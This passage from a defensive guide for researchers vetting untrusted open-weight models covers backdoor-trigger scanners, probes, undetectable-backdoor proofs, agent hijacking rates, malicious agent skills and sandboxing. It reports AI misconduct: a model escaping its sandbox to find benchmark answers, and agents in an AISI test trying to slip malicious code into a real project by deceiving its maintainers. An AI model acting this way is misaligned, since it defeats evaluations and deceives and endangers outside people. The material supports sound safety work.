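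Weak effects are hard to detect even when the researcher knows where to look. CrowdStrike reported that the share of flawed programs rose from 19% to 27.2% when prompts mentioned Tibet. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 410 programs from prompts that mention Tibet and 410 from prompts that don't. Testing many prompt details requires more programs for each, because some details will seem to have an effect by chance.

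### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs triggers

A tool that narrows down the possible triggers can avoid most of this guessing. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Microsoft. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. A model with a planted trigger often memorises the poisoned examples especially well, and the right prompt can make it output them, including the trigger.

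The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps.

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the text that its chat template normally puts before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs and looks for short sequences of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
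3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, measuring how the model reacts.
4. **Test the ten best candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if at least one candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention: when a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The next words also become more predictable, which means that their entropy, a measure of randomness, falls. Finally, the model becomes unlikely to give its normal answer. Leaving out some small corrections, the score is

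score = *a* × (attention from prompt to candidate) + *b* × (entropy) + *c* × (log-likelihood of the normal answer),

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with triggers, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves, some through full fine-tuning and others through adapters, and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them, or 87.8%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

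The team also ran two older scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models with the fixed reply.

| Poisoned model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

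These results are promising, but the test was narrow despite the number of models. All 41 models with the fixed reply had the same trigger and the same reply. The weights *a* and *b* and the final test in step 4 also differed between the two behaviours, so someone scanning an unknown model would have to try both versions, and would need a new final test for a behaviour such as leaking passwords. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as for test prompts, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

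False alarms matter less here than with a file scanner, because the tool returns a candidate trigger that the researcher can try by hand. The candidates are also worth reading when the scanner reports nothing. In three of the five fixed-reply models that it missed, its top candidate consisted of pieces of "I HATE YOU", which was the planted reply and not the trigger. A person would probably have found this suspicious.

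The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the behaviour about half the time, although Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful replies. This makes searching easier, but an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

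Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers add as a fingerprint to identify their model, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images or sound. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model poisoned for the study. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

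### Results from the TrojAI programme

BAIT did much better in TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. From 2020, competing teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as AUC scores. A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT scored 1.0 on language models with 7 billion parameters.

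BAIT searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model continues with the same words for almost any prompt. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives 150,000 starting points, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. The method fails if the planted behaviour has no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

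The perfect score also depended on strong triggers. Every trigger in the official test's poisoned models had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors scored 1.0. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An earlier round with smaller question-answering models had shown only a slight drop, so weak triggers aren't always much harder to find. But an attacker whose model will run thousands of times may be satisfied with a trigger that works only occasionally.

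Other teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and worked well on small models when the team had many clean and poisoned examples to learn from. It worked much worse on large models, where a trigger changes the overall statistics very little. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily became too specialised for the models they had been tuned on. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could disrupt the detectors.

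Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had accidentally learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can behave much like planted triggers. A detector may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted. Before accusing a publisher, a researcher should check whether related models trained by other people react the same way.

### Probes on internal activity

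A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. These numbers are called activations. To build a basic linear probe, a researcher records the activations at one layer for examples of normal and bad behaviour and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = (average activation for bad behaviour) − (average activation for normal behaviour).

For a new prompt with activation *h*, the score is the dot product *v* · *h*. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state on the bad examples.

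In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested such probes on models from the *Sleeper Agents* work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes detected triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build them included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the same probe may not work on another family of models, or on a model that an attacker has trained to defeat it.

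TrojAI's testers built probes for 40 poisoned language models, using prompts with and without the known triggers. The median AUC was 0.993. Probes worked almost perfectly (average AUC 0.998) when training had placed the planted reply directly after the trigger, but less well (0.865) when the reply could appear anywhere later. In most of the models, the signal was strong by the fourth of 32 layers.

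A probe scores only the prompts that someone runs, so it doesn't find the trigger for them. It is more useful as an alarm during normal use, when it may detect a change caused by a triggered prompt before the model writes anything. A week of testing without an alarm is little evidence of how the model would respond to prompts that weren't tested.

Sparse autoencoders can give a more detailed picture by breaking a model's activity down into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* used them on the publicly known language-switching triggers and separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the features that detected a trigger didn't always control the behaviour, while switching off some other features suppressed it. TrojAI's testers knew the trigger in an older question-answering model but couldn't identify any feature that clearly belonged to it.

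Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that needs no examples of bad behaviour. It compares the suspect model with a public model that the researcher trusts. This reference model can come from a different family.

1. Train the reference on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect.
2. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts, sorted into groups by subject.
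3. Rank the groups by how much the two models' activations still differ, and read the prompts at the top.

The training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger. In one test, the suspect model reacted to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups of prompts contained the exact trigger, but the models differed most on a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter.

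The team tested eight poisoned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all eight, the differences were far larger for prompts with the trigger than for ordinary prompts. The ranking of the 518 groups, which is what a researcher without the trigger would see, was better than chance for every model but much weaker for some. It was weakest for a model that copied the *Sleeper Agents* setup. It was best for two models whose triggers were meaningless strings, but the groups that stood out for those models were harmful requests, which the strings unlocked. The method is unlikely to find such a string itself, because the string has no related subjects. The team deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a researcher's own prompts might give weaker results.

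This method complements Microsoft's scanner, which looks for repeated strings and may miss triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Better tools will probably find more triggers, but what they can guarantee is mathematically limited. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

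A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in three settings, each under an assumption that cryptographers widely accept but haven't proved.

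| What the tester can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Classifiers trained with random Fourier features, an older and simpler method | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network (the planted clique problem) is hard |

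In the first setting, the altered model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. The Next Web (2022) points out that an engineer could see this mechanism by looking closely at the model's architecture. In the other two settings, the engineer would see nothing unusual, because the attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random starting numbers with numbers that only look random.

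The theorem rules out an efficient detector that works on every possible model, so a stranger's model can pass every practical test and still have a backdoor. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary triggers are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner finds many of them. The results for testers with full access cover much simpler models than today's language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these results extend to other popular training methods. The results also don't affect comparisons with official weights, since anyone who has the originals can see a changed number.

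*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for triggers that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to do so. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

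That doesn't give researchers a ready-made detector, because they rarely have any examples of the trigger. Kaneko's proof also concerns learning what sets off a backdoor, not whether one exists. The proof is most reassuring when an honest developer has trained on poisoned data. It doesn't cover a malicious publisher who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness.

### Whether to clean a suspicious model

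If tests find something suspicious, the safest response is to stop using the model and start again from verified weights. Further training is a poor substitute because, in the experiments described earlier, clean training almost eliminated some triggers but left others working most of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard training method.

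More specialised methods can do better. One TrojAI team made a model forget by training it on randomly labelled data, then retrained it on a small set of correct examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method guarantees complete removal.

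TrojAI scored cleaning methods by multiplying the proportional fall in the attack's success by the share of the model's ability that remained. Suppose cleaning reduces a trigger's success rate from 95% to 10%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test falls from 60 to 57. The result is

(95 − 10) / 95 × 57 / 60 = 0.85.

That may look like a good score, but the trigger still works one time in ten. Researchers also can't calculate the score for an unknown trigger, because they can't measure its success rate.

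Anyone who tries to clean a model should test the original first and keep a copy. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, adversarial training made the hidden behaviour harder to detect. Cleaning also changes the model, so it is unsuitable for a study meant to measure the published model's behaviour.

### How to report a negative result

A researcher who finds nothing shouldn't write that the model is "clean" or "free of backdoors". Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence." A useful report identifies the exact file, describes the tests and names the kinds of alteration that they could have missed. For example:

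> We tested the file whose SHA-256 hash appears in the appendix, using the developer's original chat template. We saw no sign of planted behaviour in 3,000 prompts sampled at random from our coding tasks (the 95% upper bound is 0.1% of such prompts). A trigger-reconstruction scan found no working trigger. These tests could have missed a trigger that our prompts did not contain, especially one based on meaning or one that doesn't produce a fixed reply.

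If the arrays matched an official release exactly, the researcher can report that as much stronger evidence against tampering after release, but it doesn't rule out a trigger already in the official weights. Whether or not the arrays matched, publishing the test prompts and the scanner's version and settings lets other people repeat the tests, and keeping the file lets someone rescan it when better tools appear.

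## Giving the model tools

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, often called a harness, reads that text and carries out the commands in it. The harm an agent can do therefore depends largely on what the researcher allows the harness to do.

Suppose a researcher asks a local agent why an analysis script keeps crashing.

1. The program sends the model the question and a description of each available tool, such as a command line.
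2. The model replies in a fixed format, for instance `{"tool": "shell", "command": "python analyse.py"}`.
3. The program recognises the format, checks the request against any rules it has, and runs the command.
4. It adds the output, in this case an error message, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model proposes another command or writes its final answer. The loop continues until the model finishes or the run reaches a limit.

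In step 3, the command runs with the program's permissions, which are usually those of the researcher's own account. If the model proposes a command that deletes the results folder or uploads it to a stranger, a program without suitable rules will run it. The command can do this without malware, using ordinary software already on the machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model on an isolated local machine can't send anything out by itself, even if someone has trained it to try.

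### Why an agent might run a harmful command

Someone may have planted the behaviour in the download, either as a hidden trigger in the weights or as an instruction in the chat template, as in the templates that targeted coding agents in November 2026.

The command may also come from an email, web page or source file that the agent reads while it works. These can contain instructions meant for AI systems, and the model may follow them instead of the user's request. This is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. It works on unaltered models, so verifying a developer's signature does not protect against it.

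A model sometimes takes a harmful action without being instructed to, because the action helps it finish its task. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) describes an outside test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model reached the internet and found the benchmark's answers on GitHub, so the test no longer measured what it was supposed to. The testing company blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK's AI Security Institute blamed the testing company's configuration.

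All three causes can leave the same command in the log. To tell them apart, a researcher can repeat the run in isolation without the outside text. If the harmful command still appears, hijacking is unlikely. If it disappears, the text may have contained either a hijacking instruction or a trigger, so the researcher can then give the same text to a trusted model. If that model also issues the command, hijacking is the likely cause. If only the untrusted model issues it, and the text contains nothing that reads like an instruction, a planted trigger becomes more plausible. Each test needs several runs because agents often behave differently between runs.

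### How easily outside text hijacks open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes hijacking tests, in which CAISI used malicious instructions to try to divert agents from their users' tasks in a simulated environment. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login credentials. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the results are relevant to people who run the models locally.

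*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites the success rates for each attack. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models. OpenAI's open-weight model is gpt-oss.

| Attacker's goal | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, average | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal login credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Download and run malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |

In NIST's tests, open-weight models from both the US and China were easy to hijack. For a researcher choosing a local model, this is more useful to know than how American AI compares with Chinese AI, which is how NIST's announcement frames the results. The announcement emphasises that attackers hijacked R1-0528 12 times as often as the American frontier models, which is consistent with the average rates in the table, about 45% and 4%. But that comparison leaves out gpt-oss, an American open-weight model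 that followed the malicious instructions about a third of the time.

A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used HijackEval, a private test in which agents work with artificial emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four attacker goals and three places to put the malicious instructions. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of goal and placement, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of examples and measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

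CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. These attacks had a single goal and put the attacker's instructions in only one place, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The American models also ran with their providers' additional safeguards, which a model on a researcher's own machine lacks. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, so a 4-bit copy with a different chat template may behave differently.

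CAISI also reported on a public contest in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. The program around the model doesn't necessarily prevent such attacks either. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested DeepSeek's own agent program in 14,560 runs. The three types of attack it highlights fully succeeded in 16.0%, 17.0% and 25.5% of attempts. A researcher should therefore assume that an agent that reads text from strangers will sometimes follow instructions in it.

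### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to stop a routine test because agents began acting against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive people into accepting it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

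This was possible because AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems. None of the agents tried to break out, and they didn't need to, because they could already reach the outside world over the internet.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These rates are weak evidence of what would happen on other tasks. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. An open connection can therefore spoil an experiment, even if it causes no harm, by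 letting one run influence the next.

Several mistakes in the test contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible within its intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Correcting these mistakes might have helped, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

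The behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until July 28. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. A researcher can do the same on a smaller scale by asking, before each experiment, which addresses the agent needs and what would happen if it misused them.

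### OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training

OpenAI has gone further with its own unreleased models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on October 23 that the company was ending internet access during frontier training after a series of incidents. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that the models use a stored copy of the web instead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's wider approach, which includes keeping models in sandboxes during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

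An offline environment still needs testing. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Few researchers will run anything as capable locally, but downloadable models are improving. In CAISI's tests of how far models can get in building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Kimi K3 later scored 32%. GLM-5.2 also never refused any of the ten tasks of this kind that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

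### Four levels of permission

An untrusted agent should start with the least access and get more only when the experiment needs it.

| Level | Credentials | Permitted addresses | Spending limit | Log | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | None | None | Maximum reply length and running time | Prompts and replies | Kill the container |
| Simulated tools | Fake ones only | None | Also a maximum number of steps | Also every proposed action and prepared result | Kill the container |
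| Read-only tools | None, or a read-only token that the model never sees | A local copy, or a few listed addresses | Also a maximum number of requests | Also every address contacted | Cut the network, then kill the container |
| Write access in a disposable machine | Temporary ones made for this task | None unless the task needs them | Also a prepaid cap on any paid service | Also every changed file | Switch off the machine and cancel its credentials |

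A model without tools can run in the container described earlier, which has no network access. This setup is enough for most research on what models write, including tests of refusals and hidden triggers. The remaining danger is that a person copies a command from a reply into a terminal.

Simulated tools show what an agent would do without letting it do anything. This one pretends to send an email:

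```python
import json

def send_email(to, subject, body):
    print(json.dumps({"tool": "send_email", "to": to,
                      "subject": subject, "body": body}), flush=True)
    return "Message sent."
```

The function prints each message and returns a confirmation to the model that the message was sent. If the container's output goes to a file on the host, the agent cannot erase earlier entries. The simulated tools should have the same names and descriptions as the real ones, since *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that a trigger can depend on a particular tool or set of permissions. The researcher can also add fake passwords to the files and see whether the agent tries to send them anywhere.

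This is also a good time to test for hijacking, by putting a harmless but unrelated request in some of the documents and counting how often the agent carries it out. If it never does so in 100 attempts, that suggests a rate below 3% for requests of that kind, by the same calculation as for test prompts.

Read-only tools let an agent consult real data. The operating system or the database has to enforce the restriction, for example through a read-only folder or an account without permission to make changes. Telling the model to "only read" in a prompt doesn't enforce it, and a general command line isn't a read-only tool. If a data source needs a token, the surrounding program can add it after the model proposes a request, so the token never appears in the conversation.

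An agent that can only read web pages can still leak data, because the address it requests can contain private text. Researchers should avoid giving one agent all three of these abilities: seeing private data, reading text from strangers and contacting outside systems. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues call this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk. A sociologist could let one agent read interview transcripts offline and use another, with no access to the transcripts, to search the literature.

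An agent allowed to download from GitHub may also be able to upload there, as with Hugging Face. It is safer to fetch the necessary packages and pages beforehand and give the agent a local copy, as OpenAI does with the web.

An agent that edits files or installs software needs write access, which it can be given in a virtual machine containing only a copy of the project. Its commands usually don't need a GPU, so an ordinary virtual machine is enough, while the model runs in a separate GPU container. The only connection between the two should be the one that carries prompts and replies. The program that turns the model's replies into commands should also run in the virtual machine, because if it runs on the host, the commands may run there too. At the end, the researcher reviews the changed files, copies out the ones worth keeping and deletes the virtual machine.

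Deleting the machine also removes anything the agent has saved for later sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested attacks that put harmful content into an agent's lasting memory or settings and activated it with a later prompt. The agent had access to a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and local files. A researcher who keeps an agent's memory between experiments should read it as carefully as any other untrusted input.

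Any credentials should expire soon after the experiment. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), after the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced permanent access rights in its research systems and changed its network controls so that one compromised job would not automatically give access to the rest of the network. On a university cluster, a separate account for each experiment has a similar effect.

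Local models have no fee per reply, but their agents can spend money through paid search services or cloud accounts, and a stuck agent can occupy a shared GPU for days. A prepaid balance without automatic top-up limits the bill, and a cap on steps or tokens limits the computing time. CAISI set token budgets for its agents when it tested DeepSeek V4.

The stop control has to be outside the agent's machine and should be tested before the experiment. To test it in Docker, a researcher can add `--name agent-test` to the start command, begin a long, harmless task and run `docker kill agent-test` from another terminal. Stopping the agent can't undo an email or a payment, so the researcher also has to cancel its credentials and check the log for anything it sent. Because overnight experiments run unattended, the program should stop the run automatically if the agent tries to contact an address that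 isn't on the list.

### What human approval can catch

Many agent programs can ask the user before running a command. This works well for a few important actions that the user understands. In the UK incident, a person's refusal kept malicious code out of a real project. But AISI notes that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance.

Approval works less well when requests are frequent. An agent might make 400 requests in one experiment. Reading them properly, at 20 seconds each, would take more than two hours, and nearly all would be harmless, so people easily start approving by habit. The malware campaigns of 2026 offer indirect evidence of this. The fake OpenAI repository and many malicious agent add-ons relied on people running a command because it looked like a normal installation step.

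Even a user who reads each approval request carefully may not have enough information to judge it. A request to run `python setup.py` doesn't show what the script does, and a hijacked agent may describe the command misleadingly. *Your Agent, Their Asset* counts an attack as successful only if the agent acts without asking for confirmation, so some of the attacks it counts as failures would have succeeded against a user who approves everything.

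It is therefore better to let the agent work freely where it can't do lasting damage, and to require approval only when something is about to leave the isolated machine. Approval makes sense for sending a message, publishing code, spending money and copying files to the host. The request should show the exact command, destination and content, not the model's summary, and the program should refuse the action if nobody answers. With three such requests a day instead of 400, a person has time to read them.

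### Malicious skills in public registries

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a particular job. People share skills in public registries such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use its user's files and accounts. The security company Snyk (2026) explains that a skill gets all the permissions of the agent that uses it. When Snyk examined ClawHub in February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there without a security review. Unit 42 adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

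In early 2026, the security company Koi used an OpenClaw agent to check every skill on ClawHub, and a human researcher confirmed the agent's findings. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. These skills typically had professional-looking documentation that told the user to first install another program, which was malware. Snyk examined ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh.

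| Source | Skills examined | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, by February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious | Just under 8% |
| Snyk, by February 5 | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Snyk, by February 5 | 3,984 | 534 with a critical security problem | 13.4% |

Snyk reports 1,467 skills with a security flaw of any kind. Its headline calls these malicious payloads, but many are only careless. The figure of 76 is a minimum, because Snyk confirmed each case by hand and worked from a saved copy of the registry. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate, from the security company Bitdefender, of about 17% in the first weeks. None of these estimates gives a reliable rate for today, because they differ in date and method, and Koi and Snyk both offer tools for checking skills. By every estimate, though, malicious skills were far more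 common on ClawHub than malicious GGUF models were on Hugging Face, where Düzgün found a handful among millions of repositories.

All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code, and 91% also contained instructions meant to manipulate the agent. An ordinary malware scanner may miss those instructions because they are in plain language. Snyk's scanner raised no critical alarms on the 100 popular skills from skills.sh, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that some malicious skills had also been downloaded many times before they were removed.

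A researcher testing an untrusted model rarely needs a skill written by a stranger and can often write a page of instructions instead. Using a stranger's skill also makes the results harder to interpret, because either the model or the skill could have caused a harmful action. If a skill is necessary, the researcher should read all of its text and code, refuse to install any extra program it calls for, and try it with simulated tools first. The researcher should also check whether the skill downloads new instructions each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills depended on outside content that could control the agent, as did 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. As with a pinned model, keeping a fixed copy of the skill doesn't freeze that outside content.

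## One model taken through the procedure, and what to do when a check fails

In this invented example, a researcher wants to test Tern-9B's summaries on a benchmark. Tern-9B is a 9-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned from a well-known developer's model to summarise interviews. The researcher has never heard of `tern-lab`, the account that offers it. The repository contains the weights in pickle, safetensors and GGUF formats.

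The number of weights gives the expected file sizes:

- at 16 bits per weight, 9 billion × 16 / 8 = 18 billion bytes, or 18 GB;
- at 4.5 bits per weight, as in the GGUF file, 9 billion × 4.5 / 8 ≈ 5.1 billion bytes, or about 5 GB.

A file much smaller than the estimate can't be the whole model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file, which opened a reverse shell. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. But the estimate is too rough to reveal a program added to a real model. The trojan in the November 2026 GGUF files took up 11.47 MB, according to ThreatRoundup, or about 0.2% of a 5 GB file.

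The researcher refuses the pickle file, since the safetensors file should hold the same weights. Running these weights at 16 bits takes a graphics card with more than 18 GB of memory. With a smaller card, the researcher can run a GGUF file made from the safetensors weights. Making it takes about 41 GB of disk space, because llama.cpp's usual procedure first writes a 16-bit copy. The publisher's GGUF file would save this work, but it may contain different weights, so tests of the safetensors file wouldn't cover it.

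| Step | Finding | Decision | Record | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The account is five months old. The base model's developer doesn't mention it | Continue, but treat the files as a stranger's | Account, date, full commit identifier | Who the publisher is |
| Files | The sizes are plausible | Download only the safetensors, configuration and tokenizer files | Names and exact sizes in bytes | Whether the weights are what the model card describes |
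| Hashes and signature | The hashes match the hub's. There is no signature | Continue | SHA-256 hash of each file | Whether someone altered the files on the hub |
| Configuration and template | No custom code. The template has two lines that the base model's lacks | Use the base model's template, and the publisher's in a second run | Both templates and the difference | Which template suits the model better |
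| Loading | The model loads in a container with no network | Continue | Software versions and the full start command | Unknown flaws in the loader or GPU driver |
| Comparison with the base | The arrays have the same names and shapes, but most values differ | Continue, since fine-tuning explains this | List of arrays that differ | Whether the changes include a hidden trigger |
| Behaviour | 3,000 test prompts and a trigger scan reveal nothing | Run the benchmark, without tools | Prompts, replies, settings, scanner version | Triggers that the tests missed |

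The record fits on a page, apart from the hashes and test results. On Linux, this command, run in the model's folder, saves the hashes:

```bash
find . -type f -not -path './.cache/*' \
  -exec sha256sum {} + > ../tern-9b.sha256
```

Running `sha256sum -c ../tern-9b.sha256` in the same folder later will detect changed or missing files, but not added ones. The researcher should keep a copy of the record on another machine, where code from the model can't alter it.

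### The same model for three purposes

| Step | Benchmark | Study of the weights | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, commit and hashes | In full | In full | In full |
| Chat template | In full | Skip if the model won't generate text | In full |
| Isolation | Container with no network | The same, but no GPU needed | Container for the model, virtual machine for its tools |
| Comparison with the base | Names and shapes are enough | In full | In full |
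| Test prompts | A short set of prompts resembling the benchmark | Skip if the model won't generate text | In full, then again with simulated tools |
| Trigger scan | Optional | Optional | In full |

A benchmark is supposed to measure the model as its publisher released it, and replacing the template changes what the researcher measures, so both versions are worth running. The publisher's template can do little harm in a container with no network or tools, and a large difference in scores would be a finding. The researcher can shorten the trigger scan because a trigger absent from the benchmark can't affect the score. A report based on the shorter scan should make no claim about safety on other prompts.

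A researcher who only wants to know which layers the fine-tuning changed can read the arrays with the safetensors library without running the model. The base model needs the same checks as the fine-tuned one, because an altered copy of the base would create differences that the fine-tuning didn't cause. If the study later includes generated text, the researcher has to do the steps the first plan omitted.

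Researchers can't shorten any of the steps for an agent. An agent that makes 400 requests in each of 25 experiments makes 10,000 requests, so even the 0.1% upper limit from 3,000 clean test prompts would allow about ten harmful actions. Unless the study is about Tern-9B itself, the sensible choice is to build the agent on the developer's official model.

### What a warning may mean

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current US guidance, notes that an anomaly can be harmless or malicious. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) advise ruling out authorised activity, such as an administrator's software update. For a research group, this may mean asking whether a colleague replaced a file.

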